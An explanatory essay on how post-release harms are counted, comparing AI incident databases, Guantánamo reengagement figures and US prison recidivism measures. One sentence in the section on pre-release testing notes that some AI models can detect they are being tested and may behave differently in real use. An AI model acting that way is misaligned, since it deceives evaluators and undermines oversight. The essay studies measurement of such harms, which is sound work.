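# Counting Harms After Release: How AI Incidents Are Defined, Confirmed, Attributed and Turned into Safety Claims

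## What is counted after release, and the choices behind the number

An AI incident count is a tally of the harms that AI systems have caused or helped to cause. Governments, researchers and volunteers keep these tallies to learn how safe the systems are in use, and the totals depend heavily on decisions the counters make before they start. An older count from outside AI shows how large the effect can be. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) tracks people the United States has transferred out of the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay. ODNI's *Summary of the Reengagement of Detainees Formerly Held at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba*, which gives the position on 1 October 2024, lists 137 of 739 former detainees (18.5%) as confirmed to have returned to terrorist activity. It lists another 97 as suspected, on evidence that is plausible but unverified or that comes from a single source.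 Including them raises the total to 234 of 739, or 31.7%.

It is hard to tell from incident counts alone whether an AI system has become more dangerous. If news outlets report twice as many injuries linked to a chatbot this year as last, the chatbot may have become more dangerous, but it is also possible that twice as many people now use it, or that journalists have started looking. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that every raw total of AI incidents combines how readily people notice and report harm, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm.

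### Why tests before release do not settle it

Developers now commonly test AI systems before release, but the results cannot stand in for a count of harms. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls such tests valuable but gives several reasons why they fall short. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs, so one run without a problem is weak evidence about the next. Some models can detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. Companies also embed models in larger systems and workflows that benchmarks, or standard test sets, do not currently measure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from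 General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) adds that some of a model's abilities may come to light only after deployment, and that a general-purpose model can be used in so many fields that it is very hard to list in advance the possible harms and the people they might affect.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, including the following three. In Almendralejo, Spain, secondary school students ran photographs of their classmates through a commercial app that produces fake nude images. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so no safeguard that works by checking the user could have protected them. In the United States, a fourteen-year-old talked for months with a companion chatbot on the platform Character.AI before he died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues point out that no single reply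 in such a relationship need cross a safety threshold, so a test that grades replies one at a time could miss the danger. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The detector's error was an ordinary one, but it became serious in a school where nobody had to confirm the alarm before an armed response.

Across the whole collection, Jiao and colleagues found that harm was associated more often with misuse, weak governance and the circumstances of deployment than with defects in the model. They treat this as provisional because their coders agreed only moderately about what had gone wrong in each incident (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want more than 0.8 for a firm conclusion). A defect that testers catch and developers repair never produces an incident, so a collection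 of incidents will contain few such defects however useful the testing was. The finding is therefore a poor guide to how well the testing worked, though it is a reason to keep monitoring after release.

### What release means for an AI system

The release date of an AI system is hard to fix. Rao and colleagues start the post-deployment period when a system is in "at least partial working operation", which includes a trial with a handful of customers. Some harms occur before then. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a developer who infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material before the model is in wide use.

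Developers also keep changing a system after people have started to rely on it. OpenAI changed the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025 and updated it again in October. Mengesha and colleagues used the company's published figures to estimate how often the default model gave an undesirable reply when users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Their estimates are about 60% of the time up to July 2025, about 20% in August and September, and about 8% from October. These are rough because OpenAI gave some of its percentages only as graphs or relative changes, and because users could choose a model other than the default. But the differences are large enough that a single figure for "ChatGPT in 2025" would average over three rather different systems.

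Counting harms after release is more complicated when one company builds another's model into its own product. There are then two releases, perhaps a year apart, and both may contribute to a harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a manual for the editors of a large public archive of incidents, defines the "system" as the whole arrangement in which the AI operates, including sensors, interfaces and human operators where they matter. Under the guide, editors record the developer, who built or supplied the technology, separately from the deployer, who put it to use.

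A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, for anyone to download. Such a release has a clear date but no clear end, because existing copies keep working even if the developer later takes the file down. Other people can run the model on their own machines, retrain it, remove its safeguards or sell products that contain it, and no central log records how much they use it. Researchers can still look for harms "since release", but they largely have to guess how much the model has been used.

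### The basic terms

In an invented case, a company runs fifty delivery robots on the pavements of one town. It tests ten of them in January with staff walking alongside, opens the service to the public with the full fleet in April, and changes the driving software in October. By the end of December the robots have made 200,000 deliveries.

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm, such as when a robot knocks a man over and he breaks a hip. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm but has not, such as a camera that fails to pick out dark clothing at dusk. A near miss is a hazard event that almost caused harm, such as a robot driving straight at a pedestrian who jumps clear.

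These boundaries follow Perset and Aranda, but others who count incidents draw them differently. Atherton and McGregor include near misses as incidents in their database, though usually only when something outside the system prevented the harm. They would record a case in which a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not one in which the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

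A report is one account of an event, such as a newspaper article, a hospital record or a complaint to the company. A count is the number of cases that meet the criteria the counter has chosen. Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, and a rate is a count divided by exposure. For example, twelve collisions with pedestrians in 200,000 deliveries is a rate of six per 100,000.

### Eight choices in every count

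Before anyone can give an incident figure for the robots, someone has to make each of the following choices, even if only by default and without writing it down.

1. The starting event puts a system under observation. For the robots it could be the January trial, the April opening or the October software change, and a count that begins in January takes in three months when staff were on hand to catch mistakes.
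2. The qualifying harm sets the threshold. A broken wrist would pass almost anyone's, but a bruise, a torn coat or a bad fright might not.
3. The source of reports limits what the counter can find. The company's logs may hold every bump that the sensors registered, while the hospital sees only people who came for treatment and the local newspaper prints the cases its readers will talk about.
4. The standard of proof fixes how good the evidence for a case must be. A counter may insist on footage from the robot's camera or may accept one person's word.
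5. The attribution rule connects the harm to the AI. If a cyclist shoves a pedestrian into a robot that is standing still, the robot's involvement is beyond doubt, since it was part of the chain of events, but a counter may also require that it caused or contributed to the injury, and may want to know whether the maker, the operator or the cyclist was responsible.
6. The unit is the thing that adds one to the total. When a robot takes a corner too fast and knocks down a woman and her son, and two newspapers, a hospital and an insurer each write it up, there are four reports, one event, two people and one robot; if the cause was a setting in the October software, there is also one fault, which the other forty-nine robots share.
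7. The exposure is what the counter divides by. Deliveries, miles, hours on the pavement and pedestrians passed are all reasonable, and a company that switches to longer routes will look worse per delivery without any change per mile.
8. The follow-up period decides when to stop looking. A man who falls on 20 December and first sees a doctor in February will be missing from a count of treated injuries that closes at the end of the year.

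Small differences on several of these points can produce very different totals. Suppose the town has records of 24 events in the robots' first year: twelve near misses, seven collisions that needed no treatment and five that sent someone to hospital. A residents' group that takes all the records at face value and includes near misses announces 24. The company starts with the five hospital cases. It drops one because it happened during the trial, another because the injured person's account is the only evidence, and the one with the cyclist because the robot was standing still, so it announces two. If each side published its working, the other would find no false statement in it.

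The choice of unit alone can greatly change a database's total. On 13 October 2025 the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), so counting reports instead of incidents would give a total more than four times as large. A single entry can also cover many harms. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, they found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries covered two individual harms, while the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarised a wide pattern, one of them a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

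Databases also sometimes count one event twice. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents automatically from the news, and its software adds articles to an existing event for only four days. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. News of a lawsuit six months after an injury, for example, could be recorded as a second incident.

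Writing such choices into the question can keep them in view. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template with four slots: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count, and over what period. For the robots, the question might be "Among pedestrians on pavements where the robots operate, how many does a robot knock down per calendar year?" This question specifies the harm, the unit, the exposure and the period. The template has no separate slot for the standard of proof or the attribution rule, though they grade the quality of the sources in a separate step. Two people could therefore accept this question and still disagree about whether to count the pedestrian whom the cyclist pushed.

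## Counting reengagement among former Guantánamo detainees

The United States opened a detention camp at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, in January 2002 and held nearly 800 men there over the following years. It has since sent most of them to other countries. People disputed how many of them then took up terrorism, because the number bore on whether to release the rest and close the camp. The government kept most of its evidence secret, so much of the argument was about what the words in its announcements meant.

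### The Pentagon's thirty

In April 2007 Daniel Dell'Orto, a senior lawyer at the Department of Defense, told a Senate committee that thirty former detainees had died or been recaptured on the battlefield. In July the department published some evidence for the figure in a release titled *Former Guantanamo Detainees who have returned to the fight*, which gave a total of "at least 30" and described seven men by name as examples. One was Mullah Shazada, who took over Taliban operations in southern Afghanistan after his release in 2003 and died fighting US forces a year later.

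The department conceded in the same release that the government "does not generally track" detainees after they leave. But it said it knew of "dozens of cases", from intelligence and the press, of detainees returning to militant activity or joining in anti-American propaganda. Its examples were a suicide bombing in Pakistan, the film *The Road to Guantánamo*, in which three British friends described their detention, and a group of Uighurs (a mostly Muslim people from western China) whom the United States had sent to Albania.

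Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall University's law school examined each of these cases in *The Meaning of "Battlefield"* (2007). The lead authors represented two Guantánamo detainees and so had a side in the dispute, though the team worked largely from government documents. The researchers could find at most fifteen people in the release: the seven named men, the three in the film and five Uighurs. They found nothing against the Britons and the Uighurs except criticism of US detention policy. The Uighurs had gone to a refugee camp, and the researchers guessed that the release counted them because of a *New York Times* article in which one of them urged American lawmakers to protect habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court.

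The cases of the seven named men did not support Dell'Orto's claim well either. The Pentagon said two of them were still active, so they had not been captured or killed. Two more, Abdullah Mehsud and Maulavi Abdul Ghaffar, did not appear under those names on the official list of everyone held at Guantánamo. Russian security forces killed Ruslan Odizhev in an apartment complex in June 2007, two months after Dell'Orto spoke. That left two men, Shazada and Mohammed Ismail, or three counting Odizhev, out of about 445 whom the United States had released. According to Denbeaux and colleagues, less than 1% of those released had returned to a battlefield and been captured or killed there.

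This is a strong answer to Dell'Orto but a poor estimate of how many men returned to violence. It would omit a man who rejoined the Taliban and survived, and the Pentagon had offered its seven names only as examples. The missing names are also weak evidence, because Denbeaux and colleagues themselves counted more than 900 different names in government records of 759 detainees. New America, a think tank in Washington, later matched Abdul Rahman Noor, whose identity the researchers had doubted, to a detainee listed as Abdul Rahman Noorani. It also noticed that the Pentagon dropped Noor from its own list in 2009, for unknown reasons.

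It is unclear whether the Britons and the Uighurs were ever among the thirty. The Pentagon said that thirty men had taken part in "anti-coalition militant activities" and mentioned propaganda separately, among the "dozens of cases". Denbeaux and colleagues treated the two passages as one list. The public editor of the *New York Times*, the paper's in-house critic, also wrote that the Pentagon had listed three men because of a film. *Should We Call it Filmfare?* (Opinio Juris, 2009) quotes the public editor's passage and a Pentagon spokesman's reply that the reports give the best information the government has at the time, and that this information changes.

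### From "battlefield" to "terrorist activity"

Officials kept changing their description of what the men had done. In April 2007 they said the men had returned to the "battlefield", and by July they said the men had taken part in "militant activities". In December the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency reported in *Former GTMO Detainee Terrorism Trends* (2007) that 31 men, about 7% of those who had left, were confirmed or suspected of "returning to terrorist activities". The agency also referred to "three years of tracking", although the Pentagon had said five months earlier that the government did not generally track the men. Both statements could be true if analysts collected reports about the men without keeping watch on them.

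By 2012, ODNI, the intelligence office that issues the current figures, was counting "terrorist or insurgent activities". Its definition at the time covered financing and recruiting as well as fighting, and attacks on "host-nation" forces as well as on the US-led coalition. The current definition adds active membership of a terrorist organisation and no longer specifies whose forces an attack must target.

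Denbeaux, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *National Security Deserves Better*, objected to the wider scope. They noted that five of the 31 men the government had named by then were Russians accused of attacking other Russians in Russia, which was not what Americans feared from a return to the battlefield. This is a good objection if the question is how much danger American soldiers face, but it is weaker if the question is whether release led to violence. A Russian court convicted two of the five over the bombing of a gas line, which is as much a harm after release as an attack in Afghanistan would be.

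The definition became narrower in one respect in April 2009, when the Pentagon excluded anti-American propaganda, according to Denbeaux and colleagues. ODNI has kept the exclusion, so a former detainee can now write a book attacking the United States without being counted. But the government has not explained whether it removed anyone it had already listed for speech, and outsiders cannot check without names. The totals are little help. If the eight Britons and Uighurs were among the thirty in July 2007 and were then removed, about nine new cases must have been added by December to reach 31. That is possible, but the eight may also have stayed on the list or never been on it.

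Another objection is that the word "reengagement" implies that a man engaged in terrorism before his detention. In 2009 the *New York Times* ran a front-page headline saying that one in seven detainees had "rejoined jihad", and changed it online the same day. In a later note, which Worthington reprints in *New York Times finally apologizes for false Guantánamo recidivism story*, the editors explained that the premise about the men's pasts "remains unproved". *Funny Numbers* (Harper's, 2009) pointed out that the Pentagon report behind the headline did not try to establish what the men had been before their detention.

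The best public evidence on this comes from the 516 unclassified summaries of evidence that the government released from detainees' status hearings. Denbeaux and colleagues found that the government alleged in only 21 of them (4%) that the detainee had ever been on a battlefield, and in only one that US forces had captured him there. The others were not necessarily innocent, since a recruiter or financier need never go near a battlefield. The summaries also do not cover several men on the Pentagon's 2007 list who had left before the hearings began.

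The Pentagon said that Noor was the man presented in an October 2001 television interview as the Taliban's "deputy defense minister". But it said it had no sign, when Shazada was released, that he belonged to any terrorist organisation. If a man goes back to his old organisation, officials probably misjudged him when they released him, but if he turns to violence for the first time, his detention may have been part of the cause. ODNI would count both as reengagement, because its definitions concern only what a man does after transfer.

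### Confirmed, suspected and the "odd" total

ODNI confirms a case when "a preponderance of information" identifies a specific former detainee as directly involved in terrorist activities. "Preponderance" ordinarily means more likely than not. The information can be biometric, such as fingerprints or a conclusive photographic match, or reliable, verified or well-corroborated intelligence. Unverified or single-source reporting is enough for a suspected case, but it must still indicate that a specific former detainee was directly involved.

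The Pentagon fact sheet *Former GTMO Detainee Terrorism Trends* (2008) used an earlier, looser definition of "suspected". Under that definition, analysts could also list a man if he was the most likely match for significant reporting about a former detainee whose identity was uncertain.

Headlines depended heavily on whether the writer added confirmed and suspected cases together. In spring 2009 the Pentagon had 27 confirmed cases and 47 suspected ones. The *New York Times* added them and arrived at one in seven former detainees, while JURIST's *Five percent of Guantanamo detainees have returned to terrorism* (2009) led with the confirmed cases, which came to one in twenty. The *Times*'s public editor called the article "seriously flawed and greatly overplayed". His main complaint, according to Democracy Now!'s *NY Times Criticized over Report "1 in 7 Detainees Rejoined Jihad"*, was that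 it did not separate confirmed cases from suspected ones.

In March 2012 the Pentagon objected to adding confirmed and suspected cases together. ODNI had just reported 95 confirmed and 72 suspected cases among 599 former detainees, and a committee of the House of Representatives had been citing a combined rate of 27%. The rate for confirmed cases alone was 15.9%. In an email to a journalist, quoted by Denbeaux and colleagues, Pentagon spokesman Todd Breasseale called the combined rate an "odd 27-28% number". He described suspicion as "a much lower bar" that triggered further review, rather like an early-warning system, and wrote that someone on the suspected list could very possibly be doing nothing against American interests. Six months later, KUNC's *Percent of Detainees Who Return to Terrorism After Release Edges Up* (2012) reported a combined total of 168 of 602, although it explained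 both categories.

Leaving out the suspected cases can lead to an undercount of reengagement. New America found that the Pentagon had listed Abdullah Ghulam Rasoul as only suspected of reengaging, although US military officials had named him as the most important Taliban commander in southern Afghanistan. Some confirmed cases may also be wrong, because confirmation requires only a preponderance of information. Suppose that each of the 137 men whom ODNI now lists as confirmed has a 90% chance of having reengaged, and each of the 97 suspected men a 40% chance. The expected number of true cases would be about 162, or 22% of everyone transferred, which lies between the confirmed rate of 18.5% and the combined rate of 31.7%. These probabilities are invented, and better estimates would require access to the files.

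### The figures for October 2024

The law requires ODNI to update its summary at least once a year, but the latest edition it has published appears to be the one for 1 October 2024, which it declassified in June 2025.

| | All transfers | Before 22 January 2009 | After 22 January 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men transferred | 739 | 532 | 207 |
| Confirmed | 137 (18.5%) | 122 (22.9%) | 15 (7.2%) |
| Confirmed and at large | 75 | 64 | 11 |
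| Suspected | 97 (13.1%) | 79 (14.8%) | 18 (8.7%) |
| Suspected and at large | 80 | 65 | 15 |

These figures do not include 11 men whom President Biden agreed, near the end of his term, to transfer to Oman. Fifteen detainees remain at the camp, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here's who's left in Guantanamo Bay* (2026).

The count includes every man who has ever reengaged. Of the 137 men confirmed to have done so, 39 are dead and 23 are in foreign custody, which leaves 75 at large. All 137 cases are relevant to whether the releases were wise, but only the men at large could pose a direct threat now, and ODNI does not say how many of them are still active.

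ODNI records in notes to the table that the Defense Intelligence Agency counts 140 confirmed and 95 suspected cases. The agency's total of 235 is only one higher than ODNI's, so the two offices seem to disagree mostly about whether a case is confirmed or suspected. The gap in confirmed cases was slightly wider in August 2020, when, according to HSToday, ODNI had 125 and the Defense Intelligence Agency and the FBI had 130. Even analysts who can read the secret files have to use judgement when they apply the definitions.

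### Why New America counted far fewer

In October 2010 the official total was 150 confirmed or suspected cases, about one in four of the men released. New America's *Guantanamo* (2011) used Pentagon reports, news stories and other public documents to identify 36 men (6% of those released) credibly linked to violence or plots against the United States or its close allies in the war. Another 12 (2%) had allegedly fought or plotted against other governments, such as Russia's.

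The choice of target explains only a little of the difference. Even with the 12 men included, New America had only 48 names, about a hundred short of the official total. Secrecy about names probably explains much more. New America could count only men it could identify, and the Pentagon, citing security, had named only about a fifth of the 150.

New America doubted that it had missed many cases, because al-Qaeda and the Taliban like to publicize former detainees who join them. This argument is reasonable for commanders and suicide bombers but less convincing for those who raise money or move people across borders. They have good reason to keep quiet, and ODNI would still count them.

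Two years later, New America separated its confirmed cases from its suspected ones. Singh (2013), in *New America Says Guantanamo Recidivism Rate Isn't as High as Intelligence Community Claims*, reported 4% confirmed, compared with ODNI's 16.1%, and 4.7% suspected, compared with 11.9%. The gap is larger for confirmed cases. This pattern would appear if the evidence needed to confirm a suspected case were mostly classified, but also if the government confirmed cases too readily. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

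### Hidden cases and late ones

The official count may also be too low. Intelligence officials told the Long War Journal, a website that follows jihadist groups, that the combined rate of about 30% in 2016 might be an underestimate because they did not track every former detainee. The website's *Estimated number of Guantanamo recidivists continues to rise* also lists cases that nobody seriously disputes. The best known is Said al-Shihri, whom the United States sent to Saudi Arabia in 2007. He went through a rehabilitation programme there and then became deputy leader of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the group behind the failed attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. The official count gives his case the same weight as that of a man who helped a fighter across a border.

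In 2012, Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall looked for former detainees who had returned to ordinary life. They searched the internet for all of the roughly 600 men released by then and found public information about 208, including an electrician, a call-centre worker and a translator for American soldiers in Afghanistan. They complained that the government never mentions such cases, but acknowledged that the 208 might not be representative. The search found nothing about the other 390 or so. Some of them may be living quietly, and others may have reengaged unnoticed. In its percentages, ODNI counts every man without a recorded case of reengagement as not having reengaged.

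Cases also take a long time to come to light. A February 2010 review, quoted by the Long War Journal, found an average of about two and a half years between a man's departure from Guantánamo and the first report that he had reengaged. That interval includes both the time before he acts and the time before anyone finds out. The 2008 fact sheet had put it at about a year and a half. Some increase was to be expected even if the men's behaviour did not change, because in 2008 nobody could yet have observed a case that took eight years to surface. The average includes only cases that have already come to light, so it tends to understate the true delay.

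The lag may help to explain the sharpest jump in the series, from 74 cases in April 2009 to 150 in October 2010. Seton Hall's *Rumsfeld Knew* (2011) objected that the government had given no reason for the increase. Only five of the 150 men had left under President Obama, so new releases were not the cause. Late discovery of older cases could account for the rest, but in the same period the government also added "insurgent" activities and attacks on host-nation forces to its definition. It has never published how many of the extra cases were counted because of that change.

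The count for the earliest releases still changes slightly. Between the editions for October 2022 and October 2024, confirmed cases among men who left before 22 January 2009 rose from 121 to 122, and suspected cases fell from 80 to 79. ODNI appears to have moved one man from suspected to confirmed more than thirteen years after he left the camp.

### Whether later releases were safer

ODNI's table divides former detainees at 22 January 2009, when President Obama ordered a new review of the 240 men still at the camp. ODNI has confirmed reengagement by 22.9% of the men who left before that date and 7.2% of those who left after it. The two groups differ in several other ways, so the review may not explain the gap.

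The earlier group has had much more time to reengage. By October 2024, all of its members had been out for over fifteen years, while six men in the later group had been released within the previous two years. Those six releases also lowered the later group's rate from 7.5% in October 2022 to 7.2% in October 2024, because the group grew from 201 to 207 while the number of confirmed cases stayed at 15.

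Older editions allow a fairer comparison. At the end of 2011, the men in the earlier group had been out for between three and ten years, and ODNI had confirmed that 92 of the 532, or 17.3%, had reengaged. By October 2024, the later group had been out for roughly as long, since 161 of its 207 members had left by the second half of 2016, about eight years earlier, and its rate was 7.2%. This comparison reduces the gap from about sixteen percentage points to ten, so unequal time since release explains part of it but probably not all.

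The comparison is still rough because many of the earlier men went home while American forces were fighting large wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They had more opportunity to join the fighting, and more soldiers and intelligence officers were there to notice if they did.

Better screening is a plausible explanation for some of what remains. Denbeaux and colleagues found that until at least 2007 the government released men largely according to nationality and diplomacy, with little regard to the risk each man posed. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, which Time published, then White House adviser John Brennan credited improvements in the review process with "significant improvements in the results". The letter came too early to be good evidence. The combined rate was 20% when he wrote it, which dates it to before October 2010, so anyone released under the new review had been free for less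 than two years. The later group's count went on rising, and in March 2016 Lawfare reported that suspected cases among Obama-era releases had doubled in six months, from 6 to 12.

Security assurances from receiving countries could also have helped. Every transfer agreement since the 2009 order has included them, and ODNI judges that enforcing them "probably has deterred many former detainees from reengagement". But the assurances began at the same time as the new review, so the table does not show their separate effects. The review also did not select everyone in the later group, because some of the men left under court orders.

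The groups may also have contained different kinds of men. Releases by nationality do not put the least dangerous men first, so they give no reason to think that the later group was riskier and its low rate therefore more impressive. Destination also matters, because ODNI considers that transfers to countries with continuing conflicts could increase the risk. By early 2011, more than half of all former detainees had gone to Afghanistan or Saudi Arabia, according to New America. ODNI does not break its figures down by country, so outsiders cannot compare men from the two periods who went to the same place.

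### Lessons for other counts after release

Anyone who counts harms after release will probably have to change a definition at some point. When that happens, it makes sense to apply the old and new definitions to the same cases for at least one period and publish both totals. If the government had done this in 2010, readers would know how much of the jump from 74 to 150 came from adding the word "insurgent" to the definition. The same applies to an AI incident database that starts or stops including near misses.

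A count based on secret records can still be checked. Denbeaux and colleagues pointed out that every detainee had a serial number and that the Pentagon could have made its 2007 list much easier to verify by printing the numbers next to the names. If publishing even a serial number would reveal too much, the organization doing the counting can give each case a permanent private identifier and let an independent reviewer examine a sample of the case files. A company could do the same with its private records of chatbot conversations. Identifiers would also show when a suspected case is confirmed or dropped, which annual totals don't show.

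Groups released at different times should be compared over the same length of time after release. For former detainees, that would mean reporting how many of those who left in each year had a confirmed case of reengagement within five years, and excluding anyone who left less than five years ago. Whoever compiles the count should also allow extra time for late reports before finalizing it.

Rates being compared should also count the same outcome. ODNI counts only terrorist activity, based largely on intelligence reports, while prison studies usually count any new crime that leads to an arrest, a conviction or a return to prison. Some commentators nonetheless compare the Guantánamo figures with recidivism among people leaving American prisons, which New America put in the 60% range.

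## Measuring recidivism after prison

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics has tracked several large groups of people after they left state prisons. According to *2018 Update on Prisoner Recidivism* (Alper, Durose and Markman, 2018), any measure of recidivism needs a starting event, such as release from prison; a measure of failure, such as a later arrest, conviction or return to prison; and a follow-up period, which generally runs from the starting event to a preset end date. Changing the measure of failure and the follow-up period can more than triple the rate for the same group of people.

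The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) covers the newest group, 408,300 people who had served sentences of at least a year. It estimates their recidivism rates from a sample of about 92,000. An expert committee set out the results in *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022), a review for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

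| People who left prison in 2012 | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 36.8% | 61.5% | 70.8% |
| Convicted | 22.9% | 45.0% | 54.4% |
| Returned to prison | 19.9% | 38.6% | 45.8% |

In the study, one person in five goes back to prison within a year, and police arrest seven in ten within five years. A governor praising the prisons and an opponent criticizing them could therefore quote very different rates, both correctly. New America's figure for American prisons, in the 60% range, is close to the three-year arrest rate, which includes arrests for disorderly conduct.

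The three rows cover slightly different groups of people. The conviction figures come from 31 of the 34 states and the return-to-prison figures from only 21, according to the Bureau's summary, which LexBlog's *BJS releases notable new recidivism data for 2012 released state prisons* (2021) reprints in part. Some of the gap between the rows may therefore reflect differences between states.

### What each measure records

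An arrest is a decision by the police. The National Academies point out that if two people commit the same crime, the police may arrest only the one who lives where there are more officers. The police also arrest some people who have done nothing. State criminal records lack the final outcome for about 30% of arrests, which makes it hard for researchers to remove the cases that prosecutors dropped.

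The charges vary widely in seriousness. Within five years, police arrested 28.3% of the 2012 group for a violent offence and 54.1% for a public order offence. Public order offences include drunk driving and carrying weapons, but also missing a court date or breaking the conditions of parole (supervised release from prison).

Counting convictions instead of arrests excludes most mistaken arrests, but it misses real crimes for which prosecutors lacked evidence or a willing witness. Most convictions come from plea bargains, so the offence on the record may be less or more serious than what the person did. According to the National Academies, nobody knows whether arrests overstate reoffending by more than convictions understate it.

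Return to prison is probably the most common measure of recidivism and the hardest to interpret. People go back to prison for new crimes, but also for technical violations, such as failing a drug test or missing an appointment with a parole officer. Durose, Cooper and Snyder's *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005* reports that within five years, 28.2% of an earlier group had received a new prison sentence, while 55.1% had gone back to prison for any reason. The first figure covers 29 states and the second covers 23, so the difference between them is only a rough guide, but it suggests that about half of those who returned did so without a new prison sentence.

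Even so, many of these people had probably committed new crimes. When someone on parole commits a burglary, it can be quicker to send him back for breaking his parole than to try him for the burglary. The National Academies cite a study by Grattet, Petersilia and Lin of more than 265,000 parole violations in California in 2003 and 2004. In 35% of them, the parolee had only broken a condition of release. The other 65% involved an alleged crime, but only about a tenth of those were serious crimes such as robbery or rape.

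A 2004 national survey of prisoners points the same way. Pfaff, whose analysis the National Academies also cite, found that 68.3% of those in prison for a technical violation said an arrest for a new crime had come first. That share may be too high for technical violations in general, because people who only missed appointments probably serve less time and so are less likely to be in prison on the day of a survey.

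There is fairly strong evidence that the label "technical violation" often covers a crime, but the California figures rest on allegations. Officials can revoke parole without a criminal conviction, and some of the people they sent back to prison might have been acquitted at trial. Treating every technical violation as a crime would therefore count people who failed a drug test, but excluding all of them would miss some people who committed robbery.

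Using two measures together can sometimes show where a result comes from. In a 2017 study that the National Academies describe, Harding and colleagues tested whether sending people to prison makes them more likely to reoffend. They found no effect on later convictions but did find one on later imprisonment, and traced the difference to technical violations. From the imprisonment figures alone, they might have concluded that prison increases reoffending.

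### When better records look like more crime

Durose and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared people released from prison in 1994 with those released in 2005. In the 12 states in both studies, the share arrested within three years rose from 66.9% to 69.3%. The 2005 group was older, which should have lowered its rate. After adjusting for age and other differences, they estimated the 2005 group's rate at 71.6%.

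Changes in police record-keeping over the decade may explain part of this apparent rise of nearly five percentage points in reoffending. States had moved paper records onto computers, electronic scanners had reduced illegible fingerprints, and local police had begun to report more arrests for minor offences. Public order offences made up 22.9% of first arrests in the 1994 group and 36.0% in the 2005 group.

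Durose and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for violent offences only, because they reasoned that police would have recorded those arrests thoroughly in both periods. The rates were 21.3% and 21.8%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Better records probably explain much of the apparent rise, though people may also have committed more minor offences. Durose and colleagues could not separate the two explanations and advised against comparing the 2005 rates with earlier ones.

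### How long to keep looking

Alper and colleagues extended the follow-up of the 2005 group to nine years. Police had arrested 68% of its members within three years of release, 79% within six and 83% within nine. Of the people with no arrest in the first three years, 47% were arrested in the next six, so it would have been premature for a programme to count them all as successes after three years.

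Three years is still a reasonable follow-up period for some purposes. It was long enough to identify 82% of the people whom police arrested at any time in the nine years, but much too short for counting arrests, because 60% of the group's nearly two million arrests came in years four to nine. The National Academies describe three years as an implicit standard in some circles, a compromise between getting results promptly and waiting until few additional people are reoffending for the first time since release.

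A longer follow-up can make the same group look worse or better, depending on the statistic. The share with at least one arrest cannot fall, because a person arrested in the first month is still counted years later. But the share arrested in a given year fell from 44% in the first year to 24% in the ninth. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (2021) shows a similar pattern over ten years. By the end, 82% had at least one arrest, while the share arrested in a given year had fallen from 43% to 22%.

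Researchers sometimes can't track a person for the whole follow-up period. In the Bureau's studies, the most common reason is death. The Bureau found that 1,595 of the 70,878 people in the 2005 sample had died within five years. Fewer than a tenth of those deaths appeared in the criminal records, and the statisticians found the rest by matching names and birth dates with a Social Security file. The Bureau removed the people who had died from the sample. Leaving them in would have lowered the five-year rate, since they could not reoffend, but only by about half a percent.

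Removing people discards what researchers learned about them before they disappeared. Researchers can instead use survival analysis, which means calculating the risk separately for each year among people still under observation. In the 2005 group, police arrested 43.4% of people in the first year. In the second year, they arrested 28.5% of those with no arrest since release, and in the third year, 20.5% of those who still had none. The chance of going three years without an arrest is therefore 0.566 × 0.715 × 0.795, or about 32%, which gives the three-year arrest rate of 68%.

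Someone who dies after two years can count toward the first two of those figures but not the third. Statisticians call such a record censored, meaning observation stopped before the outcome was known. The method works only if the people who drop out would have behaved much like those who remain.

### Counting releases and counting people

Suppose three people go to prison over a fifteen-year period. Two go once and never return. The third goes six times and stays out after the sixth. Five of their eight releases are followed by a return to prison, a rate of 62.5%, but only one of the three people (33%) ever returns.

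In *Event- and Offender-Based Recidivism Methodology Using the National Corrections Reporting Program* (2019), Rhodes, Gaes and colleagues used records from 16 states to show how much recidivism rates depend on which people are counted. Of the people who left prison in 2000, 43% had not returned by 2014. Of everyone who left prison at any time between 2000 and 2014, an estimated 65% never returned in that period. The usual method starts with one year's releases, so it overrepresents people who go in and out of prison, because they are more likely to be released in any given year.

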